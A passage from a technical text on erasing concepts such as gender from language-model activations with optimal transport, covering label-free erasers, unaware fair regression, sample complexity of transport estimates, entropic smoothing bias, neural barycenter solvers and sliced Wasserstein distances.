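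Quirke and Belrose conclude that LEACE reliably makes a feature harder to learn and that quadratic erasers should be used with caution. Backfiring is most likely when a network is trained from scratch. A frozen language model that receives QLEACE-edited activations could not learn the new shapes in the same way, but a probe trained on those activations could. A small drop in the frozen model's performance would therefore be weak evidence about leakage.

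## Erasing without knowing the label

The barycenter edit and QLEACE both apply a different map to each class, so they need the label of every input they edit. Researchers have labels for the data they use to fit an eraser, but usually not for the inputs a model receives in use. For example, a new biography comes without a gender label. Asking for the label would undermine an eraser meant to protect privacy, and the law may forbid using the label in a decision. For such inputs, the eraser has to be a single map r that takes only the activation as input and sends both classes to the same distribution.

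### Only the difference between the classes matters

Suppose that at some location the density of activations is 0.5 among women and 0.3 among men. The map r sends everyone at that location to the same place, so the shared 0.3 stays matched between the classes, and only the women's excess of 0.2 must be matched by men's excess from other locations. Over all locations, these excesses split the difference μ₀ − μ₁ into a part where class 0 is denser and a part where class 1 is denser. The map r fully erases the concept exactly when it sends both parts to the same distribution. *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) proves this for fair predictions and uses it to construct non-constant predictors that satisfy demographic parity without seeing the group.

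The map generally has to be nonlinear. In one example, both groups are normally distributed, with covariance matrices I and 2I. An affine map with matrix A turns these into AAᵀ and 2AAᵀ, which are equal only if A is zero. A label-free affine eraser can therefore fully erase this concept only by mapping every activation to the same point, whereas two affine maps, one per class, could erase it easily.

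### Two overlapping intervals

Suppose the activation is a single number, uniform on [0, 2] among women and on [1, 3] among men, and the classes are equally common. With the label, the best edit adds 0.5 to every woman's activation and subtracts 0.5 from every man's, for a mean squared change of 0.25. Without the label, a single map cannot do this, because it would have to send an activation of 1.5 to 2 for a woman and to 1 for a man.

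The women's excess lies on [0, 1] and the men's on [2, 3]. The classes are equally dense between 1 and 2. The best label-free edit leaves [1, 2] alone, adds 1 to activations below it and subtracts 1 from activations above it. Both classes are then uniform on [1, 2]. Half of the inputs move by 1, so the edit cost is 0.5, twice the label-aware cost.

No single map does better, and the class means are enough to show this. They are 1 and 2, and they must become equal. Moving activations in [1, 2] changes both means by the same amount, so only moving the outer pieces can close the gap. Each piece contains half of its class, so their average movements toward each other must add up to 2. The smallest edit that does this moves every activation in both pieces by 1.

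The extra cost depends on how much the classes overlap. If the men's interval is [s, 2 + s], with s between 0 and 2, the label-aware cost is s²/4 and the label-free cost is s/2. At s = 0.2 the classes nearly coincide, and the label-free cost is ten times the label-aware cost (0.1 compared with 0.01). At s = 2 the intervals no longer overlap and both costs are 1. The two costs are equal whenever two classes do not overlap, in any number of dimensions, because the activation then determines the label, and r can apply T₀ to activations from class 0 and T₁ to those from class 1.

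### A lower bound for vectors

EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* extends the argument about means to activation vectors. It derives the smallest label-free edit that achieves linear guardedness when the map may have any shape. For two classes, let f(x) be the probability that an input with activation x belongs to class 1. The solution is

r(x) = x − Cov(X, Z) · (f(x) − p₁) / Var f(X).

Each activation moves along the line joining the class means, by an amount that depends on how strongly it indicates one class. In the two-interval example, f is 0, ½ and 1 on the three pieces, and the formula gives exactly the edit described above.

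With the label, the smallest edit that equalises the means costs p₀p₁‖δ‖², where δ is the difference between them. Without it, the cost is

p₀p₁‖δ‖² / ρ, with ρ = Var f(X) / (p₀p₁).

The number ρ is the share of the label's variance that the activation explains. It is 1 when the activation determines the label and ½ for the two intervals. Full erasure also equalises the means, so this expression is a lower bound on the cost of any full erasure that doesn't use the label.

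The bound is already large for two equally common classes distributed as N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1). There ρ is about 0.55, so full erasure without the label requires a mean squared change of at least 1.82. The label-aware edit requires 1, and replacing every activation with 0 requires 2. Full erasure without the label therefore changes the activations almost as much as deleting the coordinate. For classes with equal means, the bound is zero and gives no information.

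### The unawareness results

Fairness researchers call a predictor "unaware" if it does not receive the protected attribute. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, look for the function of X that predicts an outcome Y with the smallest mean squared error while having the same distribution in two groups. If X is a one-number activation and Y is X itself, this function is the smallest edit that fully erases the concept without using the label.

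In general, they reduce each input to two numbers. One is η(x), the best unconstrained prediction of Y. The other measures how unevenly the groups occur at x and, up to a constant factor, is

Δ(x) = P(Z = 0 | X = x)/p₀ − P(Z = 1 | X = x)/p₁.

Its sign shows which group is denser at x. Moving one unit of excess from η to a new value y costs

(η − y)² / |Δ|.

Dividing by |Δ| accounts for the people who have to move along with the excess. Where the groups are almost balanced, |Δ| is small, so the map must move a lot of data to shift a little excess.

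The task is then a barycenter problem in which both excesses, as distributions of points (η, Δ) in the plane, move to a common distribution on the line. If a point (h₁, d₁) from one excess meets a point (h₂, d₂) from the other, the best meeting place is

(|d₂|h₁ + |d₁|h₂) / (|d₁| + |d₂|),

and the pair costs (h₁ − h₂)² / (|d₁| + |d₂|). Finding the best pairs is an ordinary transport problem with this cost. Within a pair, the point with the larger |Δ| moves further, because fewer members of the other group move with it. For the two intervals, all pairs are 2 apart and |Δ| is 2 at both ends, so a unit of excess costs 1. Each class has half a unit, which again gives 0.5. If the label is one of the features, |Δ| equals 1/p_z and the pair cost becomes p₀p₁(h₁ − h₂)², the label-aware formula.

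Divol and Gaucher prove that a unique optimal function exists, with no need for randomness, if Δ does not determine η. The precise condition is that no curve giving η as a function of Δ contains a positive share of either excess. This condition holds if η and Δ have a joint density. It also holds for the two intervals, where Δ is constant on each outer piece. It fails for the shifted normal pair, because Δ changes steadily with x and so determines x. An optimal coupling still exists in such cases, but implementing it may require a randomised eraser.

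Unlike the label-aware solution, this one has no explicit formula like the averaged quantiles, and it can reverse the order of people within a group. In the interval example, a woman at 0.9 moves to 1.9 while a woman at 1.1 stays where she is. Divol and Gaucher prove that such reversals are unavoidable if every x can occur in both groups and η is not already fair. For a one-number activation, this is because a strictly increasing map can be undone, so if its output were independent of the label, the original activation would have been too.

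Yes-or-no decisions are also harder to derive without the label. If the label is available, applying a cutoff to the optimal fair score gives the best fair classifier at every cutoff. Otherwise, this works only if everyone the best fair classifier rejects at a lenient cutoff is also rejected at every stricter one, and Divol and Gaucher construct a case where that condition fails.

### Vector outputs and more classes

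These theorems apply only to two groups and to outputs that are a single number. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, extend them to partial fairness under the same restrictions and describe handling more than two groups as an open challenge. As in the label-aware case, a W2 penalty narrows every gap, while a total variation penalty merges only the pairs that need the least change.

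The pairing argument still works for whole activation vectors if squared Euclidean distance replaces (h₁ − h₂)². With two classes and a randomised eraser, the minimum label-free cost is therefore a transport cost in any dimension. The proof that an ordinary function attains this minimum does not automatically carry over. The problem also no longer reduces to two numbers, because the eraser must use every coordinate of the activation as well as Δ. With three or more classes, the map must balance several differences at once, and the problem no longer splits into one pair of excesses. *Free Form LEACE* handles vectors and any number of classes, but guarantees only linear guardedness. It also needs an estimate of f. EleutherAI describes estimating f as difficult in high dimensions and suggests learning it with a neural network.

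### Predicting the label instead

A common shortcut is to train a classifier for the concept and apply the map for whichever class it predicts. For the two intervals, the best classifier predicts "woman" below 1.5 and "man" above, and is right 75% of the time. The shortcut then adds 0.5 to activations below 1.5 and subtracts 0.5 from those above. This moves activations by a mean squared distance of 0.25 but doesn't lower the best accuracy, because a probe that predicts "woman" below 1.5 is still right 75% of the time. The class means, now 1.25 and 1.75, still differ, so even linear guardedness fails.

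A simple bound explains when the shortcut works. Let ε_z be the classifier's error rate in class z. Each class reaches the barycenter except for the share ε_z that receives the wrong map, so the total variation distance between the edited classes is at most ε₀ + ε₁. The best probe's balanced accuracy is therefore at most

½ + ½(ε₀ + ε₁).

If the classes barely overlap, the classifier is rarely wrong and little leakage remains. For N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), it is wrong 16% of the time, and the shortcut lowers the best possible accuracy from 84% to 64%.

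The source of the predicted label also matters. Suppose a separate record gives the wrong gender for a random 25% of people, regardless of their activations. If we use that record to erase gender in the two-interval example, the best accuracy at recovering gender afterward is 62.5%, compared with 75% if we use the classifier, which has the same error rate. The classifier's errors are concentrated where the classes overlap, and it adds no information beyond the activation.

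Generali Lince and colleagues recommend treating a noisy label as one more feature rather than as the truth. The eraser then uses the probability of each class given both the activation and the recorded label. With the 25% error rate, full erasure of the two intervals is possible again, with an edit size between 0.4 and 0.5. The lower figure comes from the bound on means, and the upper one from ignoring the recorded label.

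They also compared the shortcut with their own unaware method on real data. Their method estimates η and Δ, solves the transport problem between the two excesses, and trains a regression model to apply the result to new inputs. They predicted the grades of 20,649 law students and the violent crime rates of 1,994 US communities, with a binary racial attribute. The shortcut gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than their method. On the crime data it also did worse than FairReg, an earlier unaware method that chooses predictions from a fixed grid. Their transport method came close to the results of methods that knew the attribute. The W2 penalty gave better trade-offs than the total variation penalty, even when they measured unfairness by total variation.

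### Erasers that never need the label

The table compares the options on the two intervals.

| Eraser | Label it uses | Edit cost | Best probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift each class by 0.5 | True | 0.25 | 50% |
| Shift by predicted class | Predicted from the activation | 0.25 | 75% |
| Shift by recorded class | Recorded, 25% wrong | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| Move the outer pieces onto [1, 2] | None | 0.50 | 50% |
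| LEACE | None | 0.58 | 50% |
| Move [2, 3] onto [0, 1] | None | 1.00 | 50% |

LEACE achieves full erasure here only because it maps everything to 1.5. In higher dimensions it usually leaves nonlinear leakage, as does ALF-QLEACE from Quirke and Belrose. These two methods and the classifier-based shortcut cannot backfire, because all three are label-free.

The edit in the last row has twice the transport cost of the best label-free edit but retains more information. The best label-free edit sends a woman at 0.5 and a woman at 1.5 to the same place, so even someone who knows the label cannot recover the original activation. The edit in the last row moves [2, 3] onto [0, 1] and leaves the rest alone, which makes both classes uniform on [0, 2], and anyone with the label can undo it. With the true label, there was no need to choose between a small edit and a reversible one, because the smallest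 edit was also reversible.

The autoencoder in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* is designed for this kind of reversibility. Its encoder does not use the label, and training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than a small edit, so it does not favor the map with the smaller edit. The paper's one-to-one assumption implies that the activation determines the label, so the classes do not overlap. With two classes, a label-free eraser can then match the label-aware minimum. If probes cannot predict gender perfectly from real activations because the classes overlap, the assumption fails and the label-free eraser again needs a larger edit than the label-aware one.

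## Estimating transport from samples, and the bias of entropic smoothing

The erasers described so far assume known class distributions, but in practice we have only a finite sample of activations from each class. A sample of reasonable size gives usable estimates of the means and covariances, which are all that LEACE and QLEACE need. Full erasure depends on the whole distribution, which is hard to estimate well in high dimensions even from a very large sample.

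### How slowly sampled distances converge

Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, study the W2 distance between a distribution and a random sample of n points from it. If the distribution has a density in d > 4 dimensions, this distance shrinks roughly like

n^(−1/d).

The lower bound holds for any n points, however they are chosen. Balls of radius r around n points cover a volume proportional to n·r^d, so r can't shrink faster than n^(−1/d) if the balls still have to cover most of the distribution.

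Halving the error therefore takes about 2^d times as much data. For a BERT activation with 768 coordinates, that factor has 232 digits. Less data is needed if the activations lie close to a surface of lower dimension k, called the intrinsic dimension, because k then replaces d. With k = 10, halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data. Weed and Bach also show that the error can fall faster while the sample is small. Tightly clustered data, for example, look like a handful of points until the sample is large enough to reveal the shape of each cluster.

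The sampled distance between two classes has the same problem, and it is worst when the classes coincide, which is the goal of erasure. Suppose both classes follow the same normal distribution, with variance 1 in each of 768 coordinates, and we record 10,000 activations from each. The true W2 distance is 0. But two random points are about 1,536 apart in squared distance, and even the nearest of 10,000 candidates is usually more than 1,200 away. With equal class shares, the formula p₀p₁W2² then puts the mean squared edit needed for full erasure above 300, more than a third of the total variance, although no edit is needed. A second sample would give nearly the same estimate, since the sampled distance varies little around its average.

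If the classes are far apart, the error in the squared distance shrinks faster. *Finite-sample bounds for regularized optimal transport* (González-Sanz, Nutz and Stromme, 2026) gives n^(−2/d) as the best rate any method can guarantee when d > 4. At this rate, halving the error in ten dimensions takes 32 times as much data. Sliced distances, which compare one-dimensional projections, avoid the dependence on d but use a weaker notion of distance.

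### No leakage in the sample, leakage on new data

With equal samples of women and men, exact transport pairs each woman's activation with one man's and moves both to their midpoint. Every edited point then occurs once with each label, so no probe can exceed 50% accuracy on these points, whatever the dimension or sample size. A random pairing would do just as well, so we can't infer anything from this result about new activations.

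The pairing also doesn't determine where a new activation should go. Balakrishnan, Manole and Wasserman (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Optimal Transport Maps*, describe a simple extension that treats a new point like its nearest neighbour in the sample. An eraser using this extension would send a new woman's activation to the midpoint assigned to the nearest woman's activation in the training data, and do the same for men.

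This extension leaks even in one dimension. New activations can land only on the n midpoints. The share of women landing on a given midpoint depends on the gaps around one training woman, and the share of men depends on the gaps around her partner. These gaps are random and independent, so the two shares usually differ. For large n, the total variation distance between the edited classes is about 3/8, and the best probe is right about 69% of the time. More training data doesn't lower the probe's accuracy, although the W2 distance between the edited classes goes to zero. A probe needs many fresh labelled activations to exploit the pattern, but an attacker may have them. Tests of a transport eraser, like tests of LEACE, should therefore use activations held out from fitting.

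The nearest-neighbour map nonetheless estimates the transport map with close to the lowest possible mean squared error. Balakrishnan and colleagues show that this error shrinks as n^(−2/d), up to a logarithmic factor, if the true map neither stretches nor compresses space too strongly. No method achieves a faster rate without further assumptions. Smoother densities allow faster rates, but the estimators that achieve them are hard to compute in high dimensions.

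If the target consists of separate clusters and the starting distribution does not, the true map has to split the distribution and is therefore discontinuous. The general error bound for estimating such maps shrinks only as n^(−1/(3d)), even when the starting distribution is known exactly. In ten dimensions, halving that bound takes about a billion times as much data.

### Computing a barycenter is hard with many classes

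Even with perfect samples, the barycenter can be infeasible to compute. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà (2021), in *Wasserstein barycenters are NP-hard to compute*, prove that no algorithm can find the barycenter's cost in time polynomial in the number of classes, the number of points per class and the dimension, unless P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, since it would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

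The difficulty comes from finding the tightest groups with one point from every class. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà show that this task can encode the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a network contains k nodes that are all linked to one another. They represent each node by a vector that marks its links, so that the vectors of linked nodes lie closer together, and give every class a copy of all the nodes. Finding the tightest group is then enough to decide whether the network contains such a clique.

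The result does not affect a concept with two values, because two classes require only one ordinary transport problem. For any fixed number of classes K, a linear program with n^K variables gives the exact answer in polynomial time, but with 1,000 biographies for each of the 28 professions, the program would have 10^84 variables. Exact algorithms also run in polynomial time for any fixed dimension d, but that time grows like (nK)^d.

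Approximating the cost to high precision is hard too, under a slightly stronger assumption. But it is easy to get within a factor of two of the minimum cost by restricting the barycenter to points that already occur in some class. For example, if one class sits at −1 and an equally common one at 1, this restriction rules out the midpoint and doubles the edit cost from 1 to 2. Another simplification is to fix the number of points in the barycenter. *Sample complexity of optimal transport barycenters with discrete support* (2025) gives error bounds for this case, which depend on the smallest sample size when the classes have different sample sizes.

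### Entropic transport and Sinkhorn's algorithm

Most practical methods solve a smoothed problem instead. Entropic transport looks for the coupling of μ and ν that minimises

E[½‖X − Y‖²] + ε·KL(π ‖ μ⊗ν),

where π is the joint distribution of X and Y, and μ⊗ν is the coupling in which they are independent. The KL term is the mutual information between an activation's start and its destination. It penalises a coupling for tying each start to a single destination, and ε sets the strength of the penalty. As ε goes to zero, the solution approaches the optimal coupling. As ε grows, it approaches independence.

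For samples x₁, …, x_n and y₁, …, y_m with equal weights, Sinkhorn's algorithm solves the problem by repeated rescaling:

1. Compute K_ij = exp(−‖x_i − y_j‖²/(2ε)) for every pair, and set every v_j to 1.
2. Set u_i to 1 divided by the average of K_ij·v_j over j. Each x_i now sends out the right amount of mass.
3. Set v_j to 1 divided by the average of K_ij·u_i over i. Each y_j now receives the right amount, but the amounts sent out may be slightly off again.
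4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both are accurate enough. The coupling gives the pair (x_i, y_j) the mass u_i·K_ij·v_j/(nm).

Each round takes about nm operations and runs well on graphics processors, whereas exact matching of n points takes on the order of n³ operations.

The coupling splits every activation among all the destinations. *Entropic estimation of optimal transport maps* (Pooladian and Niles-Weed, 2021) gets a single output by taking the average destination, T_ε(x) = E[Y | X = x]. For samples, this is a weighted average of the y_j with weights proportional to v_j·exp(−‖x − y_j‖²/(2ε)). The formula works for any x, including new activations. In general, the averaged map does not carry μ onto ν.

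For example, suppose both distributions put half of their mass at 0 and half at 1, and ε = 0.5. The best coupling leaves 73% of the mass at each point in place and sends 27% to the other point. The averaged map therefore sends 0 to 0.27 and 1 to 0.73, even though the two distributions are identical and nothing needed to move.

### What smoothing does for the sample size

If ε stays fixed, the error from sampling shrinks like 1/√n in every dimension. Genevay, Chizat and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences*, proved this for bounded data, with an expected error in the entropic cost of order

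e^(κ/ε)·(1 + ε^(−⌊d/2⌋))/√n,

where κ grows with the diameter of the data. The exponential factor makes the bound enormous when ε is small. Mena and Weed (2019), in *Statistical bounds for entropic optimal transport*, removed it and allowed unbounded data whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a spread of about σ. Their bound is

K_d·ε·(1 + σ^(⌈5d/2⌉+6)/ε^(⌈5d/4⌉+3))/√n,

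where K_d depends only on the dimension.

With smoothing, the dimension appears in the exponent of ε instead of the exponent of n. In ten dimensions, Mena and Weed's bound grows like ε^(−15) when ε is small, so halving ε would require about a billion times as much data to keep the bound unchanged. González-Sanz and colleagues prove a much better rate for bounded data, where the average error of their entropic estimate grows only slightly faster than ε^(−k/2)/√n and k is the smaller of the two intrinsic dimensions. For k = 10, halving ε then requires roughly 1,024 times as much data, the same factor needed to halve the error without smoothing.

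A large ε needs less data but approximates the true transport cost poorly. For small ε, Genevay and colleagues bound the gap between the entropic and true costs by about 2εd·log(1/ε), which also grows with the dimension d. González-Sanz and colleagues choose ε to balance this gap against the sampling error, which gives an error bound of about n^(−1/(k+2)) for the true cost. In ten dimensions (k = d = 10), halving this bound takes around 4,000 times as much data. Replacing the KL term with a quadratic penalty improves their bound to n^(−2/(d+4)), which reduces the factor to 128, compared with 32 for the best possible method.

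The averaged map has the same trade-off. *Statistical Rates for Entropic Optimal Transport in the Discrete to SubGaussian Regime* (2026) shows that the map's squared error can shrink like 1/n when one of the distributions consists of finitely many points. But this error is measured against the smoothed map at the same ε, not the optimal transport map. Pooladian and Niles-Weed let ε shrink with n and measure the error against the optimal map. In high dimensions, they guarantee a rate of only about n^(−1/d), while the best possible rate is n^(−2/d), although the averaged map did better than its competitors in their experiments.

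### Shrinkage

For normal distributions, we can calculate the bias exactly. Take the entropic coupling of N(0, σ²) with itself, where the ideal edit is to do nothing. For a given correlation ρ between X and Y, the coupling with the least mutual information is jointly normal, and the objective is

σ²(1 − ρ) − (ε/2)·log(1 − ρ²).

Setting the derivative with respect to ρ to zero gives ρ² + (ε/σ²)ρ − 1 = 0, so

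ρ = √(1 + (ε/2σ²)²) − ε/(2σ²).

The averaged map, T_ε(x) = ρx, shrinks every activation by the factor ρ. At ε = σ², ρ is 0.618 and the edited activations keep only 38% of their variance. At ε = 0.1σ², ρ is 0.951 and they keep 90%.

In several dimensions, each principal axis shrinks according to its own variance. If ε is a tenth of the variance along the widest axis, an axis with a hundredth of that variance shrinks to 0.099 times its original length and nearly disappears. An ε that seems small compared with the overall spread can therefore delete many low-variance directions, whether or not they carry the concept.

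Shrinkage alone doesn't reveal the label. For the classes N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), the averaged maps to the barycenter N(0, 1) shrink both classes by the same factor, so the edited classes have the same distribution. The label is fully erased, but the edit is larger than necessary.

The label leaks when the classes have different spreads. Between N(0, a²) and N(0, b²), the same calculation gives

ρ = √(1 + (ε/2ab)²) − ε/(2ab),

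and the edited activations have standard deviation ρb. Since ρ depends on a, a narrow class ends up narrower than a wide one. The table shows the result for the earlier pair, with women's activations following N(0, 1) and men's N(0, 9), when the averaged maps aim at the exact barycenter N(0, 4).

| ε | Women's edited standard deviation | Men's edited standard deviation | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
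| 0 (exact transport) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 50.0% |
| 0.4 | 1.81 | 1.93 | 51.6% |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.84 | 54.0% |
| 4 | 0.83 | 1.44 | 63.1% |

As ε grows further, both maps approach multiplication by the same small number, b²/ε. The edited activations shrink toward zero, but the men's are again three times as spread out as the women's, so the best probe again predicts gender with the original 74% accuracy.

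A linear probe would miss this leakage. The average of E[Y | X] is always E[Y], so each class has the target's mean after its averaged map is applied. The edited activations are therefore linearly guarded at any ε, and the leakage appears only in their variances and other higher moments.

One way to stop the leakage is to draw the destination at random from the entropic coupling instead of averaging. Each edited class then follows the target distribution exactly, so the erasure is complete if the coupling is accurate. However, the edit is larger. For the pair in the table, the mean squared edit at ε = 1 is 1.92, compared with 1 for exact transport.

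### Debiasing and its limits

Entropic smoothing can also bias the target ν. If ν minimises the weighted sum of entropic costs and every class follows N(0, σ²), the solution is N(0, σ² − ε), or a single point if ε exceeds σ². Some methods penalise the negative entropy of the coupling instead of its KL divergence from independence, and the solution is then N(0, σ² + ε), which is too wide. *Optimal Transport Barycenter via Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Kim, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting blur in barycenters computed from images.

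Genevay and colleagues use a correction called the Sinkhorn divergence. If W_ε is the entropic cost, the divergence is

W_ε(μ, ν) − ½W_ε(μ, μ) − ½W_ε(ν, ν),

which is zero when μ and ν are equal. A debiased barycenter minimises the weighted sum of these divergences. When all classes are the same normal distribution, it returns that distribution unchanged. For the women and men in the table, the exact barycenter has a standard deviation of 2. At ε = 1 the entropic barycenter has 1.74 and the debiased one 2.005. At ε = 4 the figures are 0.80 and 2.06.

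Correcting the target does not correct the maps, however, and the table already assumes a perfect target. We can debias the map as well by adding back the shrinkage that each class would suffer if we transported it to itself:

x + T_ε(x) − S_ε(x),

where S_ε is the averaged map from the class to itself. For the same pair, this lowers the best probe's accuracy from 54.0% to 50.7% at ε = 1 and from 63.1% to 55.9% at ε = 4. The remaining leakage comes from the difference in spread, which the correction only partly removes.

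Debiasing doesn't remove the dependence on dimension either. *Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence* (2020) bounds the sampling error of the divergence by a constant times (1 + ε^(−⌊d/2⌋))/√n. Genevay and colleagues saw this pattern when they computed the divergence between two samples from the same uniform distribution on a cube, repeating each experiment 300 times. For ε of 1 or more, the divergence fell at the same rate in every dimension they tried as the samples grew. For smaller ε, it fell more slowly in higher dimensions.

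### Barycenters without smoothing, and neural solvers

Kim and colleagues compute barycenters without smoothing by representing each distribution as a density on a grid. Updating one class takes about m·log m operations for m grid points, compared with m³ for linear programming, and the method can average images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. But they say it is mainly limited to two or three dimensions. In ten dimensions, a grid with only ten values per coordinate needs ten billion points, so the method suits activations only after a drastic reduction in dimension.

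Neural solvers replace the grid with networks trained on samples. In the method of Kolesov, Mokrov and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Barycenters of Distributions with Neural Optimal Transport*, each class z has a map T_z and a potential f_z, a function that assigns a score to every location. The maps try to minimise

Σ p_z E[½‖X − T_z(X)‖² − f_z(T_z(X)) | Z = z],

while the potentials try to maximise it, subject to Σ p_z f_z = 0 everywhere. If all edited classes have the same distribution, this constraint makes the scores cancel on average and leaves only the edit cost. If they differ, the potentials can exploit the difference to raise the objective without limit.

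With two equally common classes, f₁ = −f₀, and the score term is half the difference between the classes' average scores. The potential therefore acts as a probe, trained against an eraser that is penalized for every change it makes to the activations. The trained maps apply directly to new activations. This kind of adversarial training scales to images, and Xu and Strohmer also tested barycenter erasure on photographs of faces. But the maps remove only the differences that the potential network detects, and another probe may detect more.

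Kolesov and colleagues bound the error of the learned maps by how far the networks are from solving the two halves of the contest, a total shortfall we can call δ. For ordinary transport the bound is in W2 distance and requires a convexity condition, so it says little about leakage. A version with a KL penalty of strength ε gives randomised maps and a bound in total variation, which does limit leakage. For two equally common classes, it implies that no probe is right more often than

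½ + √(δ/ε).

A shortfall of one hundredth of ε would cap the accuracy at 60%. However, δ depends on the true optimal value, which is unknown for real activations, and the KL penalty again changes the barycenter.

Solvers can be tested on normally distributed classes, because the fixed-point algorithm gives the barycenter of such classes to any desired precision. But a solver can come close to the known barycenter and still leave the class easy to identify. Suppose the barycenter has variance 1 in each of 768 coordinates, and the two learned maps are correct except for small shifts in opposite directions, each with a squared length of 7.68. The mean squared error is only 1% of the total variance, but the edited means are 5.5 standard deviations apart, and a linear probe identifies the class 99.7% of the time. Applying LEACE afterwards would remove this error, but not errors in the variances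 or in the shape of the distributions. A test of a neural eraser therefore needs newly trained probes as well as a comparison with the known barycenter.

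## Sliced distances in high dimensions

In one dimension, sorting solves the transport problem exactly. Sliced distances use this for activation vectors by comparing two classes only through one-dimensional projections. They need little compute and few samples, but they can be close to zero even when a linear probe detects the concept without error.

### Averaging over projections

A direction θ is a vector of length 1, and projecting an activation x onto it gives the number θ·x. Write μ^θ for the distribution of these numbers when x follows μ. The sliced W2 distance averages the squared W2 distance over all directions:

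SW2(μ, ν)² = average over θ of W2(μ^θ, ν^θ)².

For n activations from each class, the usual algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw L random directions, by generating vectors of independent normal numbers and scaling each to length 1.
2. Project all activations onto each direction.
3. For each direction, sort both lists of numbers and average the squared differences between entries of equal rank.
4. Average the results over the L directions.

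Nadjahi, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Approximation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Concentration of Random Projections*, report that estimating the sliced distance takes Ldn + Ln·log n operations, where L is the number of random directions, d the number of coordinates and n the number of activations per class. With 10,000 activations per class, 4,096 coordinates and 50 directions, the estimate takes about two billion operations, nearly all of them for the projections. Exact matching would take about a trillion. The error from using L directions rather than all directions shrinks in proportion to 1/√L.

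### Dilution

Suppose one class is a copy of the other, shifted by a vector Δ. Along θ the shift is θ·Δ, so the squared W2 distance between the projections is (θ·Δ)². The squared coordinates of θ add up to 1, and by symmetry each of them averages 1/d. If we choose the first coordinate axis along Δ, the average of (θ·Δ)² is therefore

‖Δ‖²/d.

Nadjahi and colleagues prove that, for any two distributions, a difference in means adds exactly this amount to the squared sliced distance between the centred distributions.

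With d = 4,096 and ‖Δ‖ = 10, the squared W2 distance is 100 and the squared sliced distance is 0.024. If the classes are normal with a standard deviation of 1 along Δ, a linear probe misclassifies fewer than one example in a million. But in 95% of random directions, the gap between the class means is below 0.31.

This makes the sliced distance a weak training penalty. Suppose two equally common classes are 10 apart, and a label-aware eraser minimises the edit cost plus the squared W2 distance between the edited classes. Moving each class a fraction t of the way to the midpoint gives an edit cost of 25t² and leaves a squared W2 distance of 100(1 − t)², so the best t is 0.8. With the sliced distance, the penalty is 4,096 times smaller and the best t is 0.001, so the gap only shrinks from 10 to 9.99.

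Multiplying the squared sliced distance by d corrects this. For any coupling (X, Y), the average of (θ·(X − Y))² over directions is ‖X − Y‖²/d, so

d · SW2² ≤ W2²,

with equality for a pure shift. For two classes, p₀p₁d·SW2² is therefore another floor under the cost of full erasure. Tran, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Learning with Sliced-Wasserstein Requires Rethinking Informative Slices*, prove a related result for data that lie in a k-dimensional subspace. The squared sliced distance is then k/d times its value within the subspace, and a larger learning rate can make up for the constant. They used 50 random directions to move one set of points onto another. With a tuned learning rate, the plain sliced distance usually did about as well as variants that search for informative directions. On handwritten digits it took 441 seconds, compared with 7,232 for a variant that looks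 for the single best direction.

The factor k/d corrects only for directions that contain no data. If activations vary in 1,000 directions and only one of them carries the concept, the concept's contribution is still diluted a thousandfold.

Rescaling also doesn't reduce the noise from sampling few directions. Each sampled θ pushes the classes together along θ, not along Δ, and the combined push points along Δ only when there are many directions. With 50 directions in 4,096 dimensions, only about 1% of the squared length of an average training step lies along Δ. The rest moves activations in directions where the class means already agreed, and multiplying by d enlarges both parts equally. Drawing fresh directions at every step lets the noise cancel over many small steps. Reusing the same 50 would leave about 99% of the squared shift unchanged. Nadjahi and colleagues report that an image generator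 trained with this distance needs more than 10,000 directions for colour photographs of 64 × 64 pixels.

Small batches add noise to the sliced distance. If two batches of 100 activations come from the same normal distribution, with variance 1 in every direction, their squared sliced distance averages roughly 0.05. That is about twice the 0.024 that the shift of length 10 contributes.

### Why random projections look normal

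A projection onto a random direction is a weighted sum of all d coordinates, with weights typically of size 1/√d. If the coordinates depend only weakly on one another and no small group of them dominates, the sum is nearly normal by the central limit theorem, even when the activations form clusters. The sum's variance is close to the total variance of the activations divided by d. Most slices therefore compare two nearly normal distributions, which can differ substantially only in mean and standard deviation.

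Nadjahi and colleagues use this to approximate the sliced distance without drawing any directions:

SW2² ≈ ‖Δ‖²/d + (√v₀ − √v₁)²/d,

where v_z is the total variance of class z. In a test with 10,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions, the formula took 0.02 seconds. Averaging over 5,000 random directions took more than 8 seconds and was less accurate. They prove that the error shrinks like d^(−1/8) when the coordinates are independent or weakly dependent, though it fell faster in their experiments. They also warn that real data may violate the condition.

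The formula captures only the difference in means and the difference in total variance. For example, suppose two normally distributed classes both have mean 0 and 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates. In one class, the first half of the coordinates have variance 1 and the second half have variance 4. In the other class, the halves are swapped. The formula gives 0 because the means and total variances are equal, even though a probe that compares the sums of squares of the two halves is practically never wrong.

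The exact squared sliced distance is hardly better, at 0.0004, because a random direction weights both halves almost equally. The squared W2 distance is 4,096. Multiplying the squared sliced distance by d, which was the right correction for a shift, raises it only to 1.8.

### What a small sliced distance guarantees

Peyré shows that the sliced distance is zero only if the two distributions are equal, because a distribution's one-dimensional projections determine it completely (the Cramér–Wold theorem). The sliced distance is also easy to estimate. For bounded data, the error from n samples shrinks like n^(−1/4) in every dimension, and like n^(−1/2) for the version SW1, which averages W1 distances. *Sharp comparisons between sliced and standard 1-Wasserstein distances* (Carlier, Figalli and colleagues, 2025) derives these rates from earlier work.

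Together, these two facts seem to offer a test for full erasure that avoids the slow convergence of sampled W2 distances. But an estimate is never exactly zero, and a small positive value guarantees very little. For distributions inside a ball of radius R, Carlier and colleagues prove

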